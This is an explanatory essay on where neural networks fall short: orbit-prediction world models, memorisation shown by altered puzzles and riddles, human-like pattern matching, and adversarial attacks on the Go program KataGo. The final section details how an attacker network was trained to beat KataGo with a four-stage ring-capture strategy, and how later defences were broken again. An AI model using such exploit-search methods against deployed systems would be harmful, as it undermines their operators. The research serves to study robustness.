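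In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tested three 2025 language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around a star and gave the true force at 10 of them, labelled only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. Anyone who recognised the outcomes as gravitational forces would have needed only one of them. Multiplying it by *r*², where *r* is the planet's distance from the star, gives the constant for that system, and dividing the constant by *r*² gives the force at any other position. Newton's law appeared many times in the models' training text, so they failed because they did not identify this as a case where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

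### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so the researchers also designed a more general test, called an inductive bias probe, to find which kinds of rule the network tends to learn. If a network has learned to represent a system by its true state, it should learn a new task in terms of that state.

The simplest version uses a token on a track with five squares. It starts on square 1 and can move right, move left or stay put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end on square 2, while "right, right" ends on square 3. A network first trains on long sequences of legal moves, and the probe then works as follows:

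1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1, so that the correct label depends only on where the token ends up.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences with their labels.
3. Record which labels the copy gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 copies, each fine-tuned on a different task.
5. Compare the sequences in pairs, across all the copies.

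Two scores summarise the comparison. If *m*(*x*) is a copy's label for sequence *x*, then

$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \text{same state}\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(m(x)=m(x') \mid \text{different states}\big)$$

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states. Neither score measures accuracy on the new task. If a square never occurred in the 100 examples, the copy can give it either label, as long as it does so consistently.

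On the five-square track, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing between states. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 after the same training, so the shortfall depends partly on the network's design.

The state of an orbit consists of six numbers, which give the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses. Because these numbers vary continuously, the researchers made each synthetic task a weighted sum of them. They then compared the transformer with a learner that received the six numbers as input. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

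### Othello boards and legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The state is the full arrangement of discs, so the game has far more states than a five-square track. A transformer trained on 20 million games gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same two measures.

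The trained network was especially likely to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. Its score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba networks, which have a different design, to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the real board. The taxi network also grouped intersections by the next moves they allowed. This makes sense, because a network that only has to predict the next move has little need to distinguish boards that allow the same ones.

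It would be a mistake to conclude that the networks learned nothing useful about the board. The researchers fine-tuned them on three new questions about it, with these results for the transformer:

| Question | Trained on games first | No earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 99.6% | 96.7% |

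Training on games greatly improved the networks' performance on these questions, although it did not improve their probe scores. Vafa and colleagues claim that networks with better probe scores do better on them, and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but omit the signs. Correlations recomputed from the published scores are about the same size but negative, so networks with higher combined probe scores tended to do worse. Much of the negative correlation is due to one untrained recurrent network with an extreme score, so the correlation does not show that the probe is misleading. But the Othello results do not support the claim that the probe predicts success on new tasks.

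### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Fine-tuning a network to test it also changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment to find out how much this matters (*The Observer Effect in World Models*, 2026). They froze the trained network and fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict the force. They then tested the readout on 50 sets of orbits with properties outside the training range.

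| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear readout of the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

During full fine-tuning, the network lost some of its information about speed and distance from the star, but kept its information about mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, but it fits the formulas less well, because the 2025 paper describes drawing those stars from a range of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

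The reply does show that the frozen network had information that tracked the force, including on unusual orbits, so the failure of fine-tuning did not prove that this information was missing. But the readout was still off by about 25% on average, so it did not amount to an exact law. As the taxi models showed, a network may also contain information without using it. Engineers commonly adapt models to new jobs by fine-tuning them, so the failure matters to them even if the original network contained better information about the force.

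### Three changes to the design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the transformer's design and changed three things, starting with the bins. Each bin is about 0.014 AU (two million kilometres) wide, and the network represents it by a list of 768 numbers that start out random. At first, bin 3,500 is no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 10. The network has to learn from examples which bins are neighbours. Unless it does, it cannot work out the distance on which gravity depends.

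The network had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined the version that Vafa's group had released, the best linear readout recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. In smaller experiments on simple waves, they found that fewer bins gave a better map, and their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But very wide bins make predictions coarse, so it is simpler to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

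Vafa's group had tried that and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to how a network generates an orbit, using each prediction as input for the next. During training, every earlier position is exactly right, so the network isn't trained to continue from a slightly wrong one. Small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this growth by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

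The second change was therefore to add random noise to the earlier positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target, so that the network learned to correct errors. Too little noise left the orbits unstable, and too much obscured the signal. With the best amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins for every training-set size tested. Without noise, bins sometimes worked better on the larger sets, which may explain the earlier finding.

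These two changes produced a better predictor, but it still did not represent force precisely. The third change limited how much of the past the network could use. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's mechanics gives approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration towards the star. The first two terms continue the last movement in a straight line, and the third bends the path inwards. In the units of this experiment, the bend is about 0.04 per step at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 2. A network with only the last two positions has to get that bend right. One with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

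Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and checked how well a linear readout could recover each sort of quantity:

| Quantity | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

The change between these extremes was gradual. The network with the longer history also predicted positions more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A developer who chose the better predictor on this data would therefore have chosen the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one.

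### What the repair took for granted

The repaired networks still learned by predicting the next position, so the original failure came from a particular design and training set, not from prediction itself. The training set mattered because every orbit in it was an ellipse. Kepler's rule was correct for all of them, so the task did not reward a network for also learning the law of gravity.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an extreme example of data that cannot determine the underlying law. In it, one planet is subject to gravity and another to a force that grows with distance, like the pull of a spring. In units where both forces equal 1 at distance 1, planets started there at the right speed move in the same circle with the same timing, and even an endless, perfect recording would not reveal which force was at work. If the experimenter instead releases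 each planet from rest at distance 2, gravity pulls with a strength of 1/4 and the spring-like force with a strength of 2, so this one experiment distinguishes the laws.

The 2025 data contained much more information than one circle, since the simple learner recovered Newton's law from them. But the repair relied on knowing what kind of law to expect. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. A scientist studying an unknown process would not know how much of the past matters, and choosing by predictive accuracy would have led to the wrong choice here.

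The force measurement is also less surprising than it seems. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration from three successive positions, so a network that accurately predicts the third position from the other two has already nearly computed the acceleration. The experiment was also easier than the original because every planet orbited a star of the same mass. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not its star's mass. On the 2025 data, where the stars' masses varied, a network limited to two positions could not have determined how much the path should bend. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with the true mechanism would handle situations far outside its training. This is plausible, but their measurements do not test it.

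Other groups have built in even more physics. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier project that recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that already contained Newton's laws of motion. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, built in less. They kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but also trained the network to predict each planet's angular momentum, a measure of orbital motion that stays constant along the orbit. The average squared error of its forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, although the results of ordinary training varied widely from run to run.

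Predictions of force improved much less. The best of Christou and colleagues' nine versions predicted positions relative to the star and had an extra training target that tied changes in its internal state to the planet's movement. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, it scored 0.54 for the direction of the force, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary network. A prediction in exactly the right direction scores 1, and one that is 57 degrees off scores 0.54. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the scores dropped to 0.41 and 0.27.

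## Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A language model's training text often includes the test problem along with its answer, so a correct response may come from memory. To find out how much a model relies on memory, researchers change a detail in a well-known problem so that the usual answer is wrong, then compare the model's accuracy on the two versions.

One such problem concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The problem is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but the proof is not obvious. Each meeting takes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours (purple minus yellow, say) either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to become maroon, purple and yellow must both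 reach zero, so their starting difference must be a multiple of three. The same applies to the other colours, and the differences on this island are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) alters a familiar puzzle about chameleons of three colors. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both change to the third color, and the puzzle asks whether they can all end up the same color. In the original, the answer is "no". The paper changes one starting number from 13 to 15, which gives 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, leaving all 47 maroon, so the correct answer is "yes". OpenAI's o1 answered "yes", but it got there by repeating the original puzzle's argument about multiples of three and finding that it no longer ruled anything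 out. It never mentioned pairing the purple chameleons with the yellow ones. So a model can rely heavily on memory even when it answers an altered puzzle correctly.

Malek and colleagues made 97 puzzles trivial in this way and gave both versions to ten models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75% on the originals to 20% on the trivial versions, o1's from 87% to 60%, and o3's from 88% to 74%. In 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the trivial puzzles, the graders found material that applied only to the original puzzle. In 22 of them, o1 essentially gave the original puzzle's solution and got the answer wrong.

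### Sums, names and irrelevant remarks

Earlier experimenters changed a task's rules, numbers or names. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models "counterfactual" tasks such as addition in base 9, where a carry is worth nine instead of ten. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. Someone adding in base 10 out of habit would say 61. The models did worse on base-9 addition than on ordinary addition.

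GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, altered school arithmetic problems by changing the numbers or adding irrelevant information, and common models did worse after either change. Malek and colleagues tried something similar on newer models, with word problems that already mentioned one irrelevant person. When they added 60 irrelevant sentences, the success rate of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 75% to 50%, and that of o1 fell from 50% to 45%. Each condition had only 20 problems, so o1's drop amounts to a single problem. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

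Malek and colleagues also varied names, as Kambhampati's group had done when GPT-4's planning collapsed, but they asked models to pick the correct negation of a logical formula from four options. On the most complex formulas, replacing single letters with random 20-character strings lowered o1's accuracy from 75% to 62% and R1's from 82% to 68%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 82%. These drops are much smaller than GPT-4's, though the tasks differ. They occurred partly because long random strings are hard to copy, and the models sometimes shortened them to single letters and then mixed them up.

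Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey published research on such weaknesses. Models are still sensitive to changes that don't affect the logic, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes. GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard versions, but small changes still cause them to make mistakes. Similarly, when models multiply large numbers, they seem to be estimating more than doing long multiplication. They tend to get the first digit of the product right and the last one wrong, although the last digit is much easier to work out. For 47,323 × 19,223, it takes only 3 × 3.

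Song and colleagues report that training on varied versions of a problem helps, but that it needs a lot of computing power and is hard to extend to other domains. Their survey necessarily lags behind the newest models, which may no longer have some of the failures it lists.

### A horse called Sunday

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet, changed a few words in each to remove the trick, and gave the altered versions to both models and people. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Another riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks (a piano). The altered version asks what has keys and can open locks, and "a locksmith" is an acceptable answer.

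Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, with every item in a separate conversation. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers report that no model used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The human participants were 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

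| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
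| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

On average, the models scored 84.9% on the original puzzles and 50.7% on the altered versions. People, by contrast, did better on the altered versions than on the originals.

Models and people also made different kinds of error. The researchers classified an answer as inventive if it relied on a trick or double meaning, and as literal if it took the question at face value. Another language model classified most of the answers, and a human coder who checked a sample largely agreed with it. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were inventive. People typically erred by taking the original riddles literally, which accounted for 57.6% of their errors on those riddles.

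The last column of the table comes from a memory test in which Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the more often it got the altered version wrong. This is good evidence that remembered answers interfere with solving the altered riddles.

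But a model can evidently memorize a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recalled 13 of the 30 riddles almost word for word, yet they had the best and the worst scores on the altered versions. The researchers estimate that Opus looked for a trick in 78% of the altered riddles and Gemini in 3%.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude too broadly that the models do not evaluate a problem's content to decide whether it needs an inventive answer. The models gave inventive answers to 83% of the originals and 50% of the altered riddles, compared with 63% and 12% for people. Changing a few words therefore considerably changed the models' approach. A model that could only return stored answers would have scored close to zero on most of the altered riddles, since the researchers wrote them to make the stored answer wrong.

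### When the altered version is harder in itself

A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that a system can't reason if the altered problem is also harder. People would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, which they have practised since childhood, but that wouldn't show that they can't reason. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the riddles, because people found the altered ones easier.

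Malek and colleagues took another approach, rewriting 64 of their trivial puzzles with new stories but the same logic. All 64 had answers simple enough for a program to check. For instance, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. If the trivial puzzles were hard in themselves, they should be just as hard in the new setting.

| | Original puzzle | Trivial version, old story | Trivial version, new story |
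|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Average of nine models | 68% | 52% | 62% |

All nine models did better with the new story. On average, they scored 16 percentage points lower on the trivial versions than on the originals, and the new stories raised their scores by about 11 points. Resemblance to the original therefore seems to explain roughly two thirds of the drop. On these 64 puzzles, o3's score did not drop, and the new story raised it by about three puzzles.

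The control has its own weaknesses. Two language models wrote the new stories, which the researchers then checked, and the rewriting may have made some questions clearer. The tested models missed 38% of the puzzles in the new stories, although the answers were meant to be obvious. Either the models fail at very simple problems even without a famous original to mislead them, or some of those problems are less clear than intended.

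### When the question is misleading

Some of the altered puzzles are strange questions. The one about the cowboy who leaves on Monday still includes the question "How is this possible?", which normally signals that something needs explaining, so a cooperative listener will look for a hidden difficulty and may well find one.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per item, but found on reading the responses that other answers also worked. For example, if the cowboy's horse is called Sunday, he can ride out on a Monday. They therefore accepted valid alternatives, and all the scores above include them. The change raised people's accuracy on the original riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%, which suggests that some riddles leave a lot of room for other valid answers. Both ways of scoring give the same overall result.

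The answer key still has a few oddities. One riddle consists of a warning about a railroad crossing, followed by the question of whether you can spell "that" without any R's. You can, because you only have to spell the word "that". The altered version changes the R's to T's, and the official answer is that it can't be done because "that" contains a T. This is listed as a literal answer, though it depends on the same wordplay as the original.

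In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles that most models had solved almost perfectly in their original form. On the altered versions, o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o scored 30%. In one, a dog crosses a river without using the bridge and "without getting a single fur wet". The answer to the familiar riddle is that the river is frozen, but the altered version is set on a hot, rainy day, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald. A person could reason carefully and still miss that answer. The researchers recognized this problem and rewrote 43 of the more open-ended items as narrower questions, such as whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

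The models' mistakes also have a statistical defence. If 99 out of 100 questions that sound like riddles have a trick, the odds in favour of a trick are 99 to 1 before the solver considers the details. To reverse those odds, a detail would have to be more than 99 times as likely in a question without a trick as in one with a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that their conclusion is the same whether one calls the behaviour pattern matching or rational inference from surface features. They are right that the answers are still wrong. But a solver that makes these errors may be able to reason about dates and still expect a trick too readily, which should be easier to correct than an inability to reason.

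### When the change looks like a mistake

Someone who hears a familiar riddle with one word changed may assume that the speaker misremembered it and answer the version the speaker meant. Language models might do the same, since they train on text full of mistakes. This would be the more helpful response if the user had made a mistake.

The objection is stronger for some items than for others. A 13 changed to a 15 could easily be a typing error. But the altered echo riddle describes something that speaks with a mouth, hears with ears and has a body, and nobody would write all of that by accident.

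An answer that corrects a supposed mistake in a puzzle should ideally mention the correction. Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave nearly the whole solution to the original puzzle without acknowledging any difference, which looks more like missing the change than correcting it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from five smaller open models. They added instructions such as not to use external knowledge and not to make assumptions about missing information. These should have helped a great deal if the models had mostly been correcting supposed mistakes, but accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the best model still got 44% of the altered puzzles wrong.

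These results don't establish how often models notice a change and ignore it. In the riddle experiment, models were asked for one definitive answer, which discouraged them from answering the question as written and asking whether the user had meant the better-known one. That would have been the most useful response.

### The missing comparison with people

Malek and colleagues intended the answers to their trivial puzzles to be obvious, but finding out whether they are requires testing people. In the riddle experiment, people got about a fifth of the trick-free questions wrong, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Many of the participants made such errors even though they can reason, so a single error doesn't show that a model can't.

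The human comparison in that experiment is valuable but uneven. People could think as long as they liked, while the models answered without extended reasoning. Participants who had just seen a question with no trick might also have expected more such questions, whereas the models saw each question in isolation. More importantly, the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle (only 8 of 600 answers), so the remaining participants mostly had no remembered answer to resist.

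A fairer comparison would use people who know the original puzzles well. Such people can overlook a changed detail. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although they know it was Noah. They are able to reason, but the question is familiar enough to prompt the answer they remember.

### Soup, stew and shared errors

Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, think this is common in human reasoning. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), they wrote 433 short questions about everyday causes and effects. For example, if soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, does the soup get warmer or colder? Each question offers two completions, so guessing would score 50%. The questions cover 11 kinds of situation, including spills, movements and directions. Some ask for the outcome, while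 others give the outcome and ask for the cause.

They compared 142 people recruited online with 46 language models. People averaged only 71%, and small changes to the questions affected their accuracy. They were 92% accurate when an action changed something, such as pouring water into an empty cup, but 79% accurate on similar questions where nothing should change. They also did slightly better on compass directions when the landmark was a distant city (64%) than when it was a nearby object, such as a painting (58%), although turning around doesn't change whether either one is north of you.

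The models tended to do badly on the same questions as people. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model, matched people best. Its average performance on the various kinds of question had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, where 1 would be a perfect match, although the match on individual questions was looser. Inattention does not explain the human errors. In a further group of 70 people, participants who were asked again about questions they had answered wrongly tended to make the same mistakes, and even to defend them.

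Other questions changed only the object. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder after Ali turned on the stove. When it was stew, fewer than 1% did. The objection to the altered riddles applies here too. If people had simply been confused between two options, about 50% would have answered correctly. A score under 1% suggests that nearly everyone read the question in the same unintended way, presumably assuming that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. If so, they used their knowledge of cooking to fill in a step that the question left out.

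### What happens inside the models

Studdiford and Lupyan could not open up their participants, but they could examine the models. They looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word of the input to another. Some heads might respond to the relation that determines the answer, and others to the particular objects involved. To find out, they ran the model on a question such as one about a painting north of Ali and replaced the output of a single head with what that head had produced for a slightly different question:

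- To test sensitivity to the relation, they changed "north" to "south", which alters the correct answer.
- To test sensitivity to content, they changed the painting to a mountain, which does not.

After each replacement, they measured how much the model's preference for the correct option over the incorrect one shifted. Suppose the correct option leads by 3 points on the model's internal scale. If the output from the "south" question cuts that lead to 1, while the output from the "mountain" question leaves it at 2.9, the head mainly carries information about the relation. They repeated this for every head, averaged the results over all the questions, and ranked the heads by the difference between the two effects.

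The researchers found both kinds of head, then switched off more and more of each and checked how well the model's answers still matched people's. In Gemma-4-12b, the match worsened quickly when they switched off the heads sensitive to content. Switching off the heads sensitive to the relation did less damage than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across 15 models.

Studdiford and Lupyan infer that pattern matching is what makes the models resemble people. The evidence is good for the models, since it comes from intervening on the parts in question, but indirect for people. Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and these models learned from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up human habits of answering without sharing the mechanism behind them.

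### Why matching patterns might be sensible

Studdiford and Lupyan also use "pattern matching" in a broader sense than most critics of language models do. On their view, a person or a network reasons by relating the whole situation to knowledge at many levels of abstraction and settling on a response that fits. Mentioning Chicago brings to mind a map, on which north stays fixed when you turn around, while mentioning a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think in compass directions.

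Studdiford and Lupyan argue that this way of reasoning suits everyday problems. An abstract rule discards detail, which helps in arithmetic or formal logic, where the problem includes everything that matters. In ordinary life, what happens after someone bumps a table depends on what is standing on it, how full it is and how hard the bump was, and most descriptions leave some of this out. A reasoner that uses everything it knows about the particular objects will usually do better than one that ignores them. People find abstract problems difficult and often rely on diagrams and written methods to solve them.

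This reasonably explains why such a habit would exist, but the habit helps the models less when the changed detail matters. It works because situations that look familiar usually turn out in familiar ways, and altered puzzles are built to be exceptions. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can also step back from a first answer and see that it was wrong. Comparing how well people and models do this may be more useful than comparing whether they avoid the initial error.

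Some models already make fewer of these errors than people do. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% on the everyday questions and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and their answers resembled people's less because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the inner workings of these models, so they draw no firm conclusion about how the models avoid the errors. They guess that the models still match patterns but learned in later training which abstractions suit which task.

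## Superhuman Go programs beaten by an unfamiliar strategy

The researchers who altered riddles chose each change by hand. In a board game, a program can search for situations that an opponent handles badly by playing against it over and over. In 2022, researchers trained a program to do this against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. The program they trained won almost every game against KataGo but loses to beginners.

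In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, which survives as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last of these points, the whole group comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Learning from games against oneself

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo uses both to search likely continuations, and each position it examines counts as one "visit". The 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above about 128 visits per move.

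The training data come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. After each batch of games, training shifts the first output towards the moves that the search ranked highest, and the second towards the actual results. The improved network then plays the next batch. The 2022 version had trained on about 57 million games.

Self-play therefore makes the training distribution depend on the learner. Suppose the network wrongly rates a certain shape as safe. Attacking and capturing the shape would expose the error, but both sides use the same network, so neither is likely to attack. The shape survives, which seems to confirm the rating. In this way, the program can keep improving at the positions it reaches while almost never encountering a whole family of others.

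KataGo's developer, David Wu, had tried to prevent such gaps. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from special positions that ordinary self-play rarely produces, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), but a developer can add only the positions he thinks of.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a small network from scratch to attack a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It had no access to KataGo's parameters, but during its search it could query KataGo's network for its reply to any move. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

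The first attacker found a trick that made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker. That one took about a million games and 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the block, while searching only 600 positions per move itself:

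| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The second attacker's strategy has four stages:

1. It builds a small group of stones in an area that KataGo will want to surround.
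2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. It fills the last empty points beside the ring and captures all of it at once, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has many chances to prevent this. The simplest defence is to capture the small group inside the ring, which has few empty points left and no good way to escape. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this almost every time.

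### Confident until one move before the capture

KataGo's estimate of its own chances typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game. It then collapsed, often just one move before the ring came off the board. In some games it swung wildly first, but usually the only output that could have warned a user gave the opposite message. (Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are a separate kind of tool.)

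The passing trick produced an even clearer mismatch. In 250 games without search, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was always above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were too unlike self-play for the estimate to be meaningful. The attacker's own network, which had trained on such games, estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% just before the end, almost exactly its true win rate. So a network of this general type can judge these positions correctly if its training includes them.

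During a game, KataGo can correct its network's mistakes only by searching, and this helps up to a point. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, each taken from KataGo's last chance to win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had played a losing move in all ten, but with 500,000 it preferred a winning move in eight. The fully trained attacker set traps that required deeper search to detect. In five positions from its games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

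### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

A person can use the strategy more effectively. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on a public Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other players have since used it against several more programs.

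The attacker is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public it ranked at about the level of a beginner. Beginners can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone else, so a single rating for playing strength cannot describe how they compare.

### Novelty by chance and novelty by design

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness in the three years before their attack.

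KataGo can be superhuman in ordinary play and still have this weakness. Suppose a dangerous ring arises by chance in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses every such game. That would lower its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. But against an opponent that can steer nearly every game towards a ring, the same weakness makes KataGo lose 97% of its games. As with the spam filter whose owner moved to Brazil, the program is the same and only the distribution of its inputs has changed, except that here an opponent chooses the distribution.

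### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings, so the researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of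 the board directly. This program reached roughly the level of the best human players.

They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
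| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last attacker's training compute looks high partly because the transformer program had trained only briefly, and partly because the figure includes the compute used to train the 2022 attacker it started from. The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. This makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from using convolutional networks, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

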